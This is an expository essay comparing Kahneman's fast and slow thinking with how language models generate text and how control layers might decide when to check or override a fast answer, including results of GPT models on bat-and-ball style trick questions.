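# Kahneman's fast and slow thinking as a template for controlling language models

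## Kahneman's two systems and how a language model produces text

Dual-process theories in psychology divide human thinking into two kinds of process, one fast and automatic, the other slow and effortful. The best-known version is by Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024), an Israeli-American psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002. His 2011 bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized the names System 1 for the fast kind and System 2 for the slow kind.

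AI researchers have since borrowed the names for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the usual comparison, System 1 is a fast generator, meaning a language model that answers directly without writing out intermediate reasoning. System 2 is a control layer, which is any component that checks, steers, stops or overrules another component's output. Whether the comparison helps anyone design such a layer depends on what Kahneman and earlier psychologists actually proposed, which is more specific than "fast" and "slow".

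### The two systems and their names

Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, his Nobel lecture, separated the two by how they operate:

| | System 1 (intuition) | System 2 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | fast | slow |
| Order of work | parallel | serial |
| Control | automatic | controlled |
| Effort | effortless | effortful |
| Basis | associative | rule-governed |
| Adaptability | slow-learning | flexible |

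In the lecture, System 1 works much like perception, but while perception is limited to what is in front of the eyes now, intuitions, like reasoned thoughts, can concern the past, the future and abstract ideas, and words alone can set them off. Kahneman assigns completing the phrase "bread and ...", hearing hostility in a voice and knowing that 2 + 2 = 4 to System 1, and filling out a tax form or checking a complicated argument to System 2. The multiplication 17 × 24 draws on both. Most people see at once that 123 and 12,609 are implausible answers, but they cannot rule out 568 without calculating the answer (408), which means taking steps in order and holding intermediate results in memory.

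Which system a person uses depends on practice as well as the difficulty of the task. A chess master sees a strong move without effort where a beginner has to search for one, because long practice has made the right response come to mind easily. Kahneman calls this ease "accessibility" and treats it as a continuum.

Kahneman credits the names "System 1" and "System 2" to the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) traces them to work that Stanovich published in 1999, where they served as labels that favoured no single theory. The underlying idea is older. *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008) dates the first use of the term "dual process" to the title of a 1975 paper by Evans and Peter Wason.

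That paper concerned Wason's four-card puzzle. In a typical version, a person sees four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, and has to say which ones to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right choice is A and 7, since only a card with an A and without a 3 can break the rule. Most people pick A and 3, or A alone. Wason and Evans found that people were largely choosing the cards named in the rule. Yet their participants gave no sign of knowing this, and explained their choices as attempts to prove the rule true or false. Wason and Evans concluded that the participants' conscious reasoning rationalised choices that had unconscious causes. Dual-process theory therefore included, from the start, the possibility that people use slow thinking only to justify a choice they have already made by fast thinking.

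Evans and Stanovich have both since dropped the word "system" and now write of "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing. "System" suggests one mechanism on each side, but System 1 is a label for many different automatic processes. They define Type 2 processing by its use of working memory (the small store in which people hold material while they work on it) and its support for hypothetical thinking. Speed and the other properties in the table are typical of each type but don't define it. Other psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of process at all.

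In *Of 2 Minds*, the opening chapter of his book as reprinted by *Scientific American*, Kahneman calls the two systems "fictitious characters" and adds that neither has a home in any one part of the brain. On his account, a sentence such as "System 2 calculates products" is a description, not an explanation. It is shorthand for saying that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort and goes badly during a left turn into traffic. An engineer who names a program "System 2", however, is naming something that exists and has inputs and outputs, and somebody had to decide when it runs.

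### Acceptance by default

According to Kahneman, the slow process, System 2, seldom steps in. System 1 continuously generates impressions, intuitions and impulses, while System 2 runs in a low-effort mode and adopts most of them with little or no change. Impressions that System 2 endorses become beliefs, and impulses it endorses become deliberate acts. System 2 also monitors what System 1 produces, but Kahneman's Nobel lecture describes this monitoring as "normally quite lax".

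Evans calls this kind of theory "default-interventionist" because the fast process supplies a default answer and the slow one may intervene. He contrasts it with "parallel-competitive" theories, such as Steven Sloman's, in which both processes run at the same time and any conflict between them needs resolving afterwards. A machine built on the default-interventionist pattern saves computation whenever it skips slow thinking, but it needs some way to decide when to use it.

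Kahneman lists three occasions when System 2 exerts itself. It does so when no intuitive answer arrives, as with 17 × 24, when an event surprises a person by violating their picture of how the world works, and when a person notices they are about to make an error, as when someone stops themselves from making an offensive remark. The list doesn't cover wrong answers that arrive promptly and surprise nobody.

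### The bat and the ball

Shane Frederick, who worked with Kahneman on the theory, used a puzzle that produces this case. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The task is to find the price of the ball.

Nearly everyone thinks first of 10 cents. Kahneman's explanation is that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and that 10 cents is a sensible sort of price for the ball. But call the price of the ball *x*, in dollars. The bat then costs *x* + 1.00, and the two together give

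*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10

2*x* = 0.10

*x* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. One addition is enough to rule out 10 cents, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Many people skip this check or fail at it. At Princeton, 47 of 93 students answered the puzzle wrongly, as did 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan, according to figures Frederick gave Kahneman for the Nobel lecture. Kahneman's book puts the failure rate above 50% at Harvard, MIT and Princeton, and above 80% at less selective universities. Frederick later made the puzzle one of three items in a short test. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* describes the test as a measure of the ability or disposition to "resist reporting the first response that comes to mind".

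Kahneman concludes that anyone who answers 10 cents did not actively check. That goes slightly too far, since a person might doubt the answer, try the sum and get it wrong. A single wrong answer is not enough to tell whether someone failed to monitor their intuition or couldn't do the arithmetic, a distinction Sinayev and Peters (2015) examine in *Cognitive Reflection Versus Calculation in Decision Making*.

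Getting from 10 cents to 5 requires three things. A person has to notice that 10 cents conflicts with the conditions of the puzzle, hold back that answer while looking for another, and compute the new answer through algebra or patient trial and error. Each of these can fail on its own.

People miss an error in their first answer when nothing about it looks odd. Another of Kahneman's examples is the syllogism "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly." Most college students accept it as valid, although the flowers that fade quickly might not include any roses. The conclusion is believable, and people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they believe. A checker with the same beliefs as the proposer may therefore catch very few errors.

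Holding back is also hard because the first answer does not go away. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the fins at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Measuring gives that person a reason to distrust the impression. Evans also reports experiments in which severe time pressure, or a second task that occupied working memory, made people judge arguments more by belief and less by logic.

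Evans suggests that people of higher cognitive ability may engage in slow reasoning no more often than others do, but succeed more often when they try. If so, reasoning better and judging better when to reason are separate goals.

### Metacognition

Psychologists call the monitoring and controlling of one's own thought metacognition, a term that goes back to the developmental psychologist John Flavell in the 1970s. Most later work uses the form that Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens gave it in 1990, which distinguishes an object level, where the thinking takes place, from a meta level, which holds a model of that thinking. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level. Control is the flow back down, which starts, stops or changes the thinking. A student is monitoring when she judges that she has not yet learned a list of French words, and exercising control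 when she goes back over it. Engineers similarly speak of a monitor, which judges how the work is going, and a controller, which acts on that judgment.

Separating monitoring from control is useful because accurate monitoring achieves nothing if no action follows, while control based on inaccurate monitoring puts effort in the wrong places. Human monitoring is known to misdirect effort in this way. In experiments by the psychologist Valerie Thompson and colleagues, people who had a strong "feeling of rightness" about their first answer spent less time reconsidering it and changed it less often. The feeling depended in part on how easily the answer had come to mind, which is a poor guide in a puzzle where the wrong answer comes to mind most easily.

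Kahneman draws a similar conclusion from the study of perception. An ambiguous figure that could be a letter or a number looks like a letter among letters and like a number among numbers, and people who see it in only one of these settings do not notice the other reading. He argues that intuition likewise tends to produce one option without any trace of the alternatives. Experienced fire captains under pressure, for example, rarely choose between plans, because only one occurs to them. Kahneman considers doubt a metacognitive achievement of System 2, since it requires recognizing that one could think incompatible things about the same object. This is a problem for the theory, and for any machine that follows it, because the doubt that should trigger slow thinking is itself a product of slow thinking.

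### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A sampling procedure picks one, the program appends it to the sequence, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(t₁, t₂, ..., tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × ... × P(tₙ | t₁, ..., tₙ₋₁)

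*On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) describes a language model as two files, a huge one of data that reflects the training and a short one with the algorithm that runs these rounds.

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether the token is obvious or hard to determine, though the amount grows somewhat as the text gets longer. Gurevich and Blass placed language models with System 1 because a model could not "stop and think" over a hard word and they knew of no established way to add slow thinking. They were writing in mid-2024, and their point about adding slow thinking was soon out of date.

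A model can get around this limit by writing intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. If it must give the price of the ball as its next token, it has one round of computation to get from the question to "5". If it first writes out the equation and simplifies it, each token of the working becomes input to later rounds. The text serves as a scratchpad, and the total computation grows with its length. In 2022, researchers showed that worked examples in the prompt, or a simple request to go step by step, were enough to elicit such chains and improved results on many reasoning problems.

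A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a verifier (a procedure that decides whether an answer is correct or permitted) scores them, and training makes the kinds of text that led to high scores more probable. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Reasoning models still generate text one token at a time, so their slow thinking consists of many fast steps and involves no separate system unless someone adds one.

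### Four jobs

Human thinking and a language model's text generation can both be described without the numbered systems, using four functions. The first is proposing an answer. The second is monitoring, which means estimating whether the proposal is good enough. The third is deciding whether to intervene, given that estimate and the effort further work would take. The fourth is deliberating, which means working out an answer by a slower route. In the bat-and-ball problem, "10 cents" comes to mind, and the person suspects that the sum comes out wrong, decides to spend a few more seconds, and does the algebra.

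Kahneman assigns proposing to System 1 and the rest to System 2, but a designer can divide the tasks differently. One program can propose and estimate its own reliability, a fixed rule can decide, and another program can deliberate.

How much computation the controller saves depends mostly on how it decides when to deliberate. If a fast answer takes *f* units of computation, monitoring it takes *m*, deliberation takes *s*, and the controller passes a fraction *p* of problems to deliberation, the average per problem is *f* + *m* + *ps*. This is less than deliberating every time only if *f* + *m* is less than (1 − *p*)*s*, so a monitor that needs nearly as much computation as deliberation saves nothing. Accuracy depends on which problems the controller passes on. It can let wrong answers through, as about half of the Princeton students did, or send correct ones for needless reworking, and a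 stricter threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. Kahneman thought constant vigilance impractical for people because System 2 is too slow to take over routine decisions. He recommended learning to recognise situations in which mistakes are likely, and trying harder when the stakes are high.

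## Where the comparison with language models holds and where it fails

### From psychology to deep learning

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, made early and prominent use of Kahneman's terms in AI in a keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Vancouver on 11 December 2019. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Bengio's slides, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019), classed the deep learning of the day as System 1, which he described as intuitive, fast, unconscious, habitual and "non-linguistic". He described System 2 as slow, logical, sequential, conscious and linguistic, and labelled it "future" deep learning.

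Bengio was mainly worried about generalization, because neural networks did well on data that resembled their training data but badly when circumstances changed. People cope better because they can recombine what they know. For example, someone trapped in a car may think of breaking the window with a headrest without having seen anybody do it. Bengio wanted neural networks to learn to do this, and did not want to return to the hand-written rules of earlier AI. He also expected slow reasoning to be efficient only if a good fast system guided its searches.

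Other researchers thought the rules were what was missing. Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, compared System 1 with machine learning and System 2 with symbolic AI, which applies logic, search and planning to explicit symbols. They called this a "very loose parallel" because human System 1 has common sense and some grasp of cause and effect, and they saw neither in machine learning. Their paper is mostly a list of questions, including whether an AI needs two sets of capabilities or more. Despite this caution, *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, still matches learning with System 1 and planning with System 2.

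### Kahneman on deep learning

Kahneman at first seemed to endorse the comparison. In *Daniel Kahneman* (January 2020), an episode of Lex Fridman's podcast, he said that deep learning was "more like a system one product than like a system two product". He said it could match patterns and anticipate what would come next, but could not reason. He called it "an interesting question" whether the approach was nearing its limits. Fridman answered with a view he attributed to the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun, that pattern matching would come to look like System 2 without much change to the architecture. That view has held up well, since reasoning models think slowly without a separate symbolic layer.

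In the same interview, though, Kahneman said that deep learning had no way to represent causality or meaning, and that human System 1 has a model of the world. Together these remarks imply that the deep learning of 2020 was not much like System 1 either.

At the AAAI conference in New York in February 2020, Kahneman said that System 1 "certainly knows language", according to d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020). This contradicts Bengio's slide. Kahneman also said he preferred the terms "implicit" and "explicit" thinking. At the same conference, Bengio still described System 2 as thought that people can express in language, according to Synced's *AAAI 2020* (2020).

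Kahneman made his fullest correction at an online event on 23 December 2020. The organisers' page, *AI Debate 2* (2020), lists his remark under the title "System 1 is not non-symbolic", and HackerNoon's *Artificial Intelligence Drawing Inspiration From Human Capabilities* transcribes an extract. In it he says the essential difference between the systems is that System 1 is something that happens to you, while System 2 is something you do. He places advanced skills in System 1 once they run automatically, along with intuitive thoughts. Since intuitive thoughts come in language, he argues, System 1 cannot be non-symbolic.

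Kahneman said that the basic component of System 1 is a representation of the world, rich enough to allow something like simulation. He argued that most events are neither expected nor surprising. For example, his listeners had not predicted his next sentence, but it would not surprise them either. People automatically distinguish normal events from surprising ones, and to do that they must already know roughly what causes what. Kahneman concluded that causality and common sense belong to System 1, not System 2.

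Kahneman places most of the knowledge in the fast system, which undercuts the engineering picture of a crude pattern matcher whose proposals are corrected by a knowledgeable reasoner. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) quotes him as saying that the idea of two systems "may have been adopted more than it should have been". He did not rule out machines catching up with humans. On the CERN podcast *Fast and slow AI*, he said he found it hard to imagine anything in the domain of intelligence for which humans would be essential.

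Today's language models fit Kahneman's richer System 1 better than the networks he was discussing did. They know language, and they compute something close to his test of normality, since a model gives every possible next token a probability *P*, and engineers call −log₂ *P* the token's "surprisal". A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. But a false sentence can have low surprisal, because surprisal measures only how unusual the text is. And while surprise activates System 2 in a person, high surprisal has no effect in a language model unless a designer has added something that responds to it.

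### One program, two labels

Gurevich and Blass (2024) placed language models with System 1, whereas Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, called GPT-4, Claude and Llama "quintessential System 2 machines". Both had sensible reasons. Gurevich and Blass were looking at the single token, and a model cannot take longer over a token when the choice is hard. Roitman looks at the whole answer. An answer of *T* tokens takes *T* passes through the network, whereas a classifier, which picks from a fixed list of options, takes one.

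In a third usage, which falls between the other two, System 1 is a model that answers directly and System 2 is a reasoning model. Roitman cites a survey by Li and colleagues that describes the progress of language models in those terms.

| Whose labelling | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2019 | the deep learning of the day | future deep learning |
| Booch and colleagues, 2020 | machine learning | logic, search and planning |
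| Gurevich and Blass, 2024 | language models | no established method yet |
| Li and colleagues, cited by Roitman | models that answer directly | reasoning models |
| Roitman, 2026 | one-pass decision models | language models in general |

All five rows compare something cheaper or simpler with something more expensive or more capable. "System 1" is a relative term here, and it means little until someone says what the other system is. For Roitman the difference is mainly one of time and money. Specialised models answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between half a second and five seconds. He acknowledges that he uses the terms as a "conceptual analogy" for sorting programs by how they compute.

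Labelling language models "fast" and "slow" loses most of what made Kahneman's theory informative, which was that it predicted particular mistakes. People who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong tend to say 10 cents rather than some other wrong amount, and the slow process usually fails to correct the mistake. Neither prediction follows from the fact that one program makes fewer passes than another. Researchers have to test whether a fast model falls for the same puzzles, because the label is at most a basis for a hypothesis.

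Kahneman's list of System 1 properties only partly fits a language model that answers directly. Such a model is fast compared with a reasoning model, arguably associative, and slow to learn in that its training takes enormous amounts of text. But it writes serially, which is a System 2 property, and it can often follow a new rule as soon as a user states it, which looks more like System 2's flexibility. It is unclear what "effortless" or "automatic" would mean for a program that does the same thing every time it runs.

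### Do the properties go together in people?

Many psychologists doubt that these properties always occur together in human beings. If they are right, a mixed score like that is weaker evidence against the comparison. Keren and Schul, in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. Their main point, in Roitman's summary, is that speed, consciousness and effort don't always go together in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate or slow yet automatic. Magda Osman had already argued in 2004 that a single system fits the evidence just as well.

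In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) attacked a version of the two-system theory in which every mental process is either intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, or the reverse on all four counts. Four yes-or-no properties allow sixteen combinations, but this version predicts only two. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts one of their counterexamples, the bat-and-ball problem. The first answer people think of, 10 cents, is uncontrollable, since no experimenter has found a way to make people think first of, say, 8 cents. It is also intentional, because it occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the puzzle. The standard illustration of System 1 therefore combines properties that the theory assigns to opposite types of process.

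Evans and Stanovich had already replied to objections of this kind in 2013. They complained that critics attacked dual-process theories as if there were one generic version, but conceded that some of the arguments worked against some of the theories. Their own version requires only a distinction between autonomous defaults and thinking that uses working memory. In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018), Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and colleagues similarly replied that Melnikoff and Bargh had criticised a typology that dual-process theorists themselves reject.

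The narrower version still fits the bat-and-ball example, since "10 cents" comes to mind without any calculation in working memory, whether or not the person meant to answer. But *The dual-process turn* (2016) argues that the revised theories fail too, partly because they are so broad. And an engineer who borrows from Evans and Stanovich gets only a default, a possible intervention, and a working memory for the intervention to use. That is a reasonable sketch of a control layer, but it doesn't support assumptions that often come with the names, such as that the slow component will be more accurate or that the checking component must be slow. What a process does doesn't determine the conditions under which it runs, so a program that checks an answer may well be faster than the one that wrote it.

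Fast thinking is also usually right. Booch and colleagues put System 1's share of human decisions at about 95%, and *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of neurosymbolic research, puts its share of thinking at 98%. It is hard to see how anyone could measure either figure, but nobody could get through a day if most of those decisions were wrong. A control layer that rechecks every fast answer will spend much of its computation on answers that were already right, and it may cause the generator to abandon some of them.

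### The switching problem

If people should override their intuitions only some of the time, something has to determine when. The psychologist Wim De Neys has pressed this problem, notably in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*.

Suppose that System 1 can produce only "10 cents" and that finding "5 cents" takes System 2. System 2 must then run before "5 cents" is available, so a conflict between the two answers cannot be what starts it, even though that conflict would be a good reason to start it. Running System 2 all the time would solve this, but it would use the effort that the arrangement was meant to save.

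De Neys responds by expanding System 1. In his model, it generates several intuitions, some of which follow logical or mathematical principles that the person has practised until they became automatic. The person goes with an intuition that is much stronger than the others, but feels unsure and begins to deliberate if two are about equally strong. This would also explain why people whose final answer to a reasoning puzzle is right have often given that answer at once. One published response, *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, objects that these additions make the theory less parsimonious and perhaps impossible to falsify. The objection seems fair unless researchers can measure the strength of each intuition independently of people's final answers.

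Every control layer that runs a slow process selectively must decide when to run it, and the number of errors that remain can depend heavily on that choice. In an example with invented figures, a fast generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A monitor flags 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, and the controller passes all 170 questions to a slow process that never errs, which leaves 20 errors. If the controller instead picked 170 questions at random, it would catch about 17 of the wrong answers and leave about 83, even though the slow process is just as accurate and runs just as often.

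A monitor's performance falls towards chance when wrong answers look like right ones. It can do worse than chance if the wrong answers look better, as they do in puzzles where the mistake comes to mind more easily than the solution. A counterpart to De Neys's remedy for language models is to generate several fast answers and escalate to slower reasoning when they disagree. This method can catch errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but it misses an error that the model repeats every time, such as giving "10 cents" as the answer to the bat-and-ball problem, because the answers all agree.

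Booch and colleagues suggest three triggers for an artificial System 2: System 1 finds no solution, a mistake would be dangerous, or somebody will need an explanation. Only the last two could catch a quick, confident error, because they depend on the situation rather than on System 1's answer. This is a good strategy for a bank or a hospital, where people know in advance which decisions matter, but it doesn't catch errors on trick questions that look routine.

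Another option is to add a component that only chooses between the fast and slow systems. *Interleaving Fast and Slow Decision Making* (Gulati, Soni and Rao, 2020) calls this component "System 0" and tests it on a modified Pac-Man game. Arbitrary switching failed, but some strategies for choosing did better than either system alone. But System 0 has to be quick to save any time, so it too chooses from limited evidence. Another component supervising System 0 would have the same problem.

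The problem is easier when checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. A single addition rules out 10 cents as the answer to the bat-and-ball problem, and a program can check a completed sudoku in far less time than it may take to solve one. The control layer can then check every answer instead of guessing. Essays and medical opinions usually can't be checked this way.

### Slow thought from fast steps

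Reasoning models deliberate more like people than it first appears. A reasoning model deliberates by repeating a fast generation step, which seems unlike a person switching from intuition to calculation.

Yet several accounts of human reasoning describe it similarly. According to the essay on working-memory augmented reasoning, System 2 is System 1 with a working memory to hold intermediate results. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, liken conscious reasoning to a top-level program that leaves most of its work to unconscious processes. They point out that even planning needs System 1 to suggest candidate plans, because there are too many possible plans to examine each one. Multiplying 17 × 24 fits this description. A person recalls without effort that 7 × 4 is 28, and the hard part is keeping track of where the 28 goes. The comparison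 is strongest here, because a chain of thought gives a language model a place to store such intermediate results.

If slow thought consists of fast steps, a bias in those steps can enter the chain at any point, so designers cannot rely on a longer chain as an independent check on the first answer. For example, a model that misreads a question may then reason carefully about the wrong question.

People and models differ more clearly in how practice affects them. In Goyal and Bengio's example, a student learning a foreign language at first applies the grammar rules slowly and later speaks fluently, perhaps having forgotten the rules. The student's slow thinking has trained their fast thinking. A language model's network normally stays fixed while people use it, so its thousandth long division takes about as many tokens as its first. Developers can imitate the effect of practice by training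 a model on solutions that it or another model has worked out at length, but they have to decide to do so.

### Deliberation without a bottleneck

Human deliberation is serial and limited in capacity. Goyal and Bengio describe a driver who chats with a passenger on the way home but has to ask the passenger to be quiet when they meet a roadblock. They explain this with the psychologist Bernard Baars's Global Workspace Theory, in which many specialised brain processes run at once but communicate through a small shared workspace. The workspace holds only a few items at a time, so reasoning has to proceed in steps.

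System 2 is serial in people, but it need not be in machines. Booch and colleagues asked whether this seriality was "a bug or a feature", and whether a machine should run parallel threads of slow reasoning. Designers can now do this easily. Each chain of thought is serial, but a computer can produce fifty at once and return the most common answer. The cost of hardware and electricity limits the number of chains, but a company can buy more of both.

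Kahneman's case for lax monitoring is weaker for language models, because it rested on the slowness of System 2, a constraint that a machine may not have. Before copying the human habit of letting most answers through, a designer needs to work out whether checking is worth its price. If checking an answer costs one cent and prevents an error once in every thousand answers, then checking every answer pays whenever an error costs more than $10.

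Some of the bottleneck in human deliberation may be worth keeping. Goyal and Bengio suggest that it forces the brain's specialised processes to exchange information in a common format, which lets people combine old knowledge in new ways. If they are right, a machine that deliberates along many separate lines could lose some of that ability. This is still a hypothesis about brains. A more immediate problem is that parallel chains of reasoning from one model tend to share its blind spots, so agreement among fifty of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people who worked separately.

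### Who can overrule whom

In Kahneman's account, System 2 can override System 1, though it doesn't always do so. For example, someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines reports them as equal even though they still look unequal. Kahneman describes System 2 as "something that you do", so in his account the person does the overriding.

A language model on its own has no separate component that can refuse to release an answer. It may write "wait, that is wrong" and then give a different answer, and such reversals often improve the result. But the same network and sampling procedure produce both the mistake and the reversal, and the reversal helps only by making better text more likely to follow. Training can make reversals more frequent or better timed without adding a separate component that can block an answer. Researchers also study whether the written reasoning reflects what produced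 the answer, a property they call faithfulness.

The contrast is easy to overstate, because Kahneman's "fictitious characters" are not separate parts of the brain either. According to the survey of neurosymbolic research, System 1 is even "ultimately in charge" while System 2 is running. Unlike psychologists, engineers can build the missing part. They can route a generator's output through a second program that blocks it, sends it back or replaces it, and anyone who reads the code can see which program overrides the other. But the code doesn't show whether the override improves the answers. If the second program rejects more good answers than bad ones and puts worse answers in their place, the generator would have done better alone.

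## Trick questions from psychology given to language models

### GPT-3 and the price of the ball

If a fast generator resembles Kahneman's System 1, it should make the mistakes that System 1 makes in people. In *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021) gave the bat-and-ball puzzle to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. They always made the bat cost $1 more than the ball but varied the total price.

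| Total price | GPT-3's answer for the ball | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| $1.20 | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| $1.30 | 30 cents | 15 cents |
| $1.70 | 70 cents | 35 cents |

When the total was the usual $1.10, GPT-3 made the common human mistake of answering 10 cents. Its answer changed when the total changed, so it was not just repeating a "10 cents" that had appeared next to the puzzle in its training text. Nye and colleagues describe the error as subtracting a dollar without checking the result against the puzzle's conditions, and they built a rule-based checker for such errors.

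GPT-3 could also have produced all four answers by simply copying the digits after the decimal point. A total of $2.30 would distinguish the two methods, since subtracting a dollar gives $1.30 and copying the cents gives 30 cents (the right answer is 65 cents). Four answers to one puzzle are too few to show how often GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to trick questions in general.

### Two hundred new questions

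Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski ran a much larger test in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), published in final form as *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023). Earlier researchers had copied Frederick's three questions word for word, and the models' training data probably included those questions and their answers. Hagendorff and his co-authors therefore prepared 200 new questions, 50 of each of Frederick's three types and 50 "semantic illusions", which are questions that contain a false assumption.

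| Type | Example | Right answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More than" | A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more. What does the camera cost? | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| Matching numbers | Seven people tailor seven jackets in seven hours. How long do four people need for four jackets? | 7 hours | 4 hours |
| Doubling | The bats in a cave double in number daily and fill it in 60 days. When is it half full? | day 59 | day 30 |
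| Semantic illusion | Where on their bodies do whales have their gills? | Whales have no gills | On the sides of their heads |

The researchers gave the questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and to 500 people recruited online, who answered four questions each. They excluded 45 people who admitted to using a language model or other outside help. For the illusions, they counted a model as fooled only if it could supply the overlooked fact when asked separately. One question asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers reset it and asked where the church is. If it did not answer Barcelona, they attributed its first answer to a lack of knowledge.

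The results for the 150 mathematical questions were:

| | Right | Tempting error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie (a smaller GPT-3) | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 (a large, late GPT-3) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The earliest models mostly failed to understand the questions. GPT-1, for example, answered a question about bats with "a lot". As the models grew, they began to make the same error as people, and the large GPT-3 models made it more often than people. The error nearly disappeared with ChatGPT. Semantic illusions showed the same pattern. GPT-3-davinci-003 fell for 72% of them, compared with 64% for people, while ChatGPT-3.5 answered 74% correctly and ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

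GPT-3-curie scored higher than the larger model in its family, but probably by luck. Nearly all its correct answers came on the matching-numbers questions, where the most frequent number in the question happens to be the answer. Small models often repeated the most frequent number on other questions too.

### With and without written reasoning

GPT-3-davinci-003 had replied in a few words, but 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers and about 85% of ChatGPT-4's included some written working. To test whether the working explained the improvement, Hagendorff and colleagues made the old model write it out and prevented the new ones from doing so.

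When Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each question, GPT-3-davinci-003 wrote out its reasoning every time. Tempting errors fell from 80% to 29%, but right answers rose only from 5% to 28%, and other errors rose from 15% to 43%. So more than half of the answers that avoided the tempting error were still wrong. Hagendorff and colleagues had argued that weak mathematics probably didn't cause the tempting errors, partly because those answers also take some arithmetic, such as halving 60. That may be true of the model's first answer, but the model often made mistakes in the algebra once it tried. It therefore both accepted bad intuitions and was unable to calculate better answers, two problems that Sinayev and Peters separate in people.

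The newer models did nearly as well when they were not allowed to reason in writing. When told to give the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, while ChatGPT-4's correct answers fell from about 95% to 88% and its tempting errors rose from 0% to 10%. Most of ChatGPT's advantage therefore came from its immediate answers. Hagendorff and colleagues attribute this to "well developed intuitions", which in Kahneman's terms would be a better System 1. Greater size is an unlikely cause, since OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training GPT-3-davinci-003 further.

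### Memorised puzzles or better fast answers

A less flattering explanation for ChatGPT's scores is contamination, meaning that the training text contained the test questions or close relatives of them. New wording stops a model from reciting a stored answer, but it does not stop it from using a stored method. The 50 "more than" questions all share one template, and the right answer is always

(total price − price difference) / 2

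For the doubling questions, the correct answer is the total time minus one unit. Hagendorff and colleagues showed how quickly a model could learn such rules by putting solved examples before each question. GPT-3-davinci-003 went from 2% to 92% on matching numbers after two examples, from 12% to 92% on doubling after seven, and from 0% to 78% on "more than" after thirty. If ChatGPT had been trained on enough similar puzzles, it could have answered these immediately without being any better at avoiding traps in other questions.

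Contamination of this kind is hard to distinguish from skill. Kahneman's chess master also sees good moves because of long practice on similar positions. Someone building a control layer needs to know how far the skill extends beyond the practised cases. The semantic illusions are better evidence that ChatGPT's skill did extend beyond them, because no formula solves the illusions and they vary much more. But OpenAI did not publish its training data, so nobody outside the company could be sure.

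*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) treats Frederick's test as likely to have appeared in models' training data, and compares original questions with modified ones. In a different test, one modification replaces the name "John" with a random name. This would detect a model that had memorised the exact text, but not one that had learned the question's template.

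A harder test removes the trap but keeps the rest of the question. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1, rather than $1 *more than the ball*, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that has learned to halve the remainder will wrongly answer 5 cents. All of Hagendorff's mathematical questions contained the trap, so they could not reveal this mistake.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built a test on this principle after a new trick question spread on social media in February 2026. The question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash the car. The car has to be at the car wash, so the answer is to drive, but only five of 53 models in a follow-up evaluation got it right every time. A model might say "drive" just because driving seems the safer recommendation. One can check for this by asking about going to the car wash to buy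 a gift card, when walking is fine.

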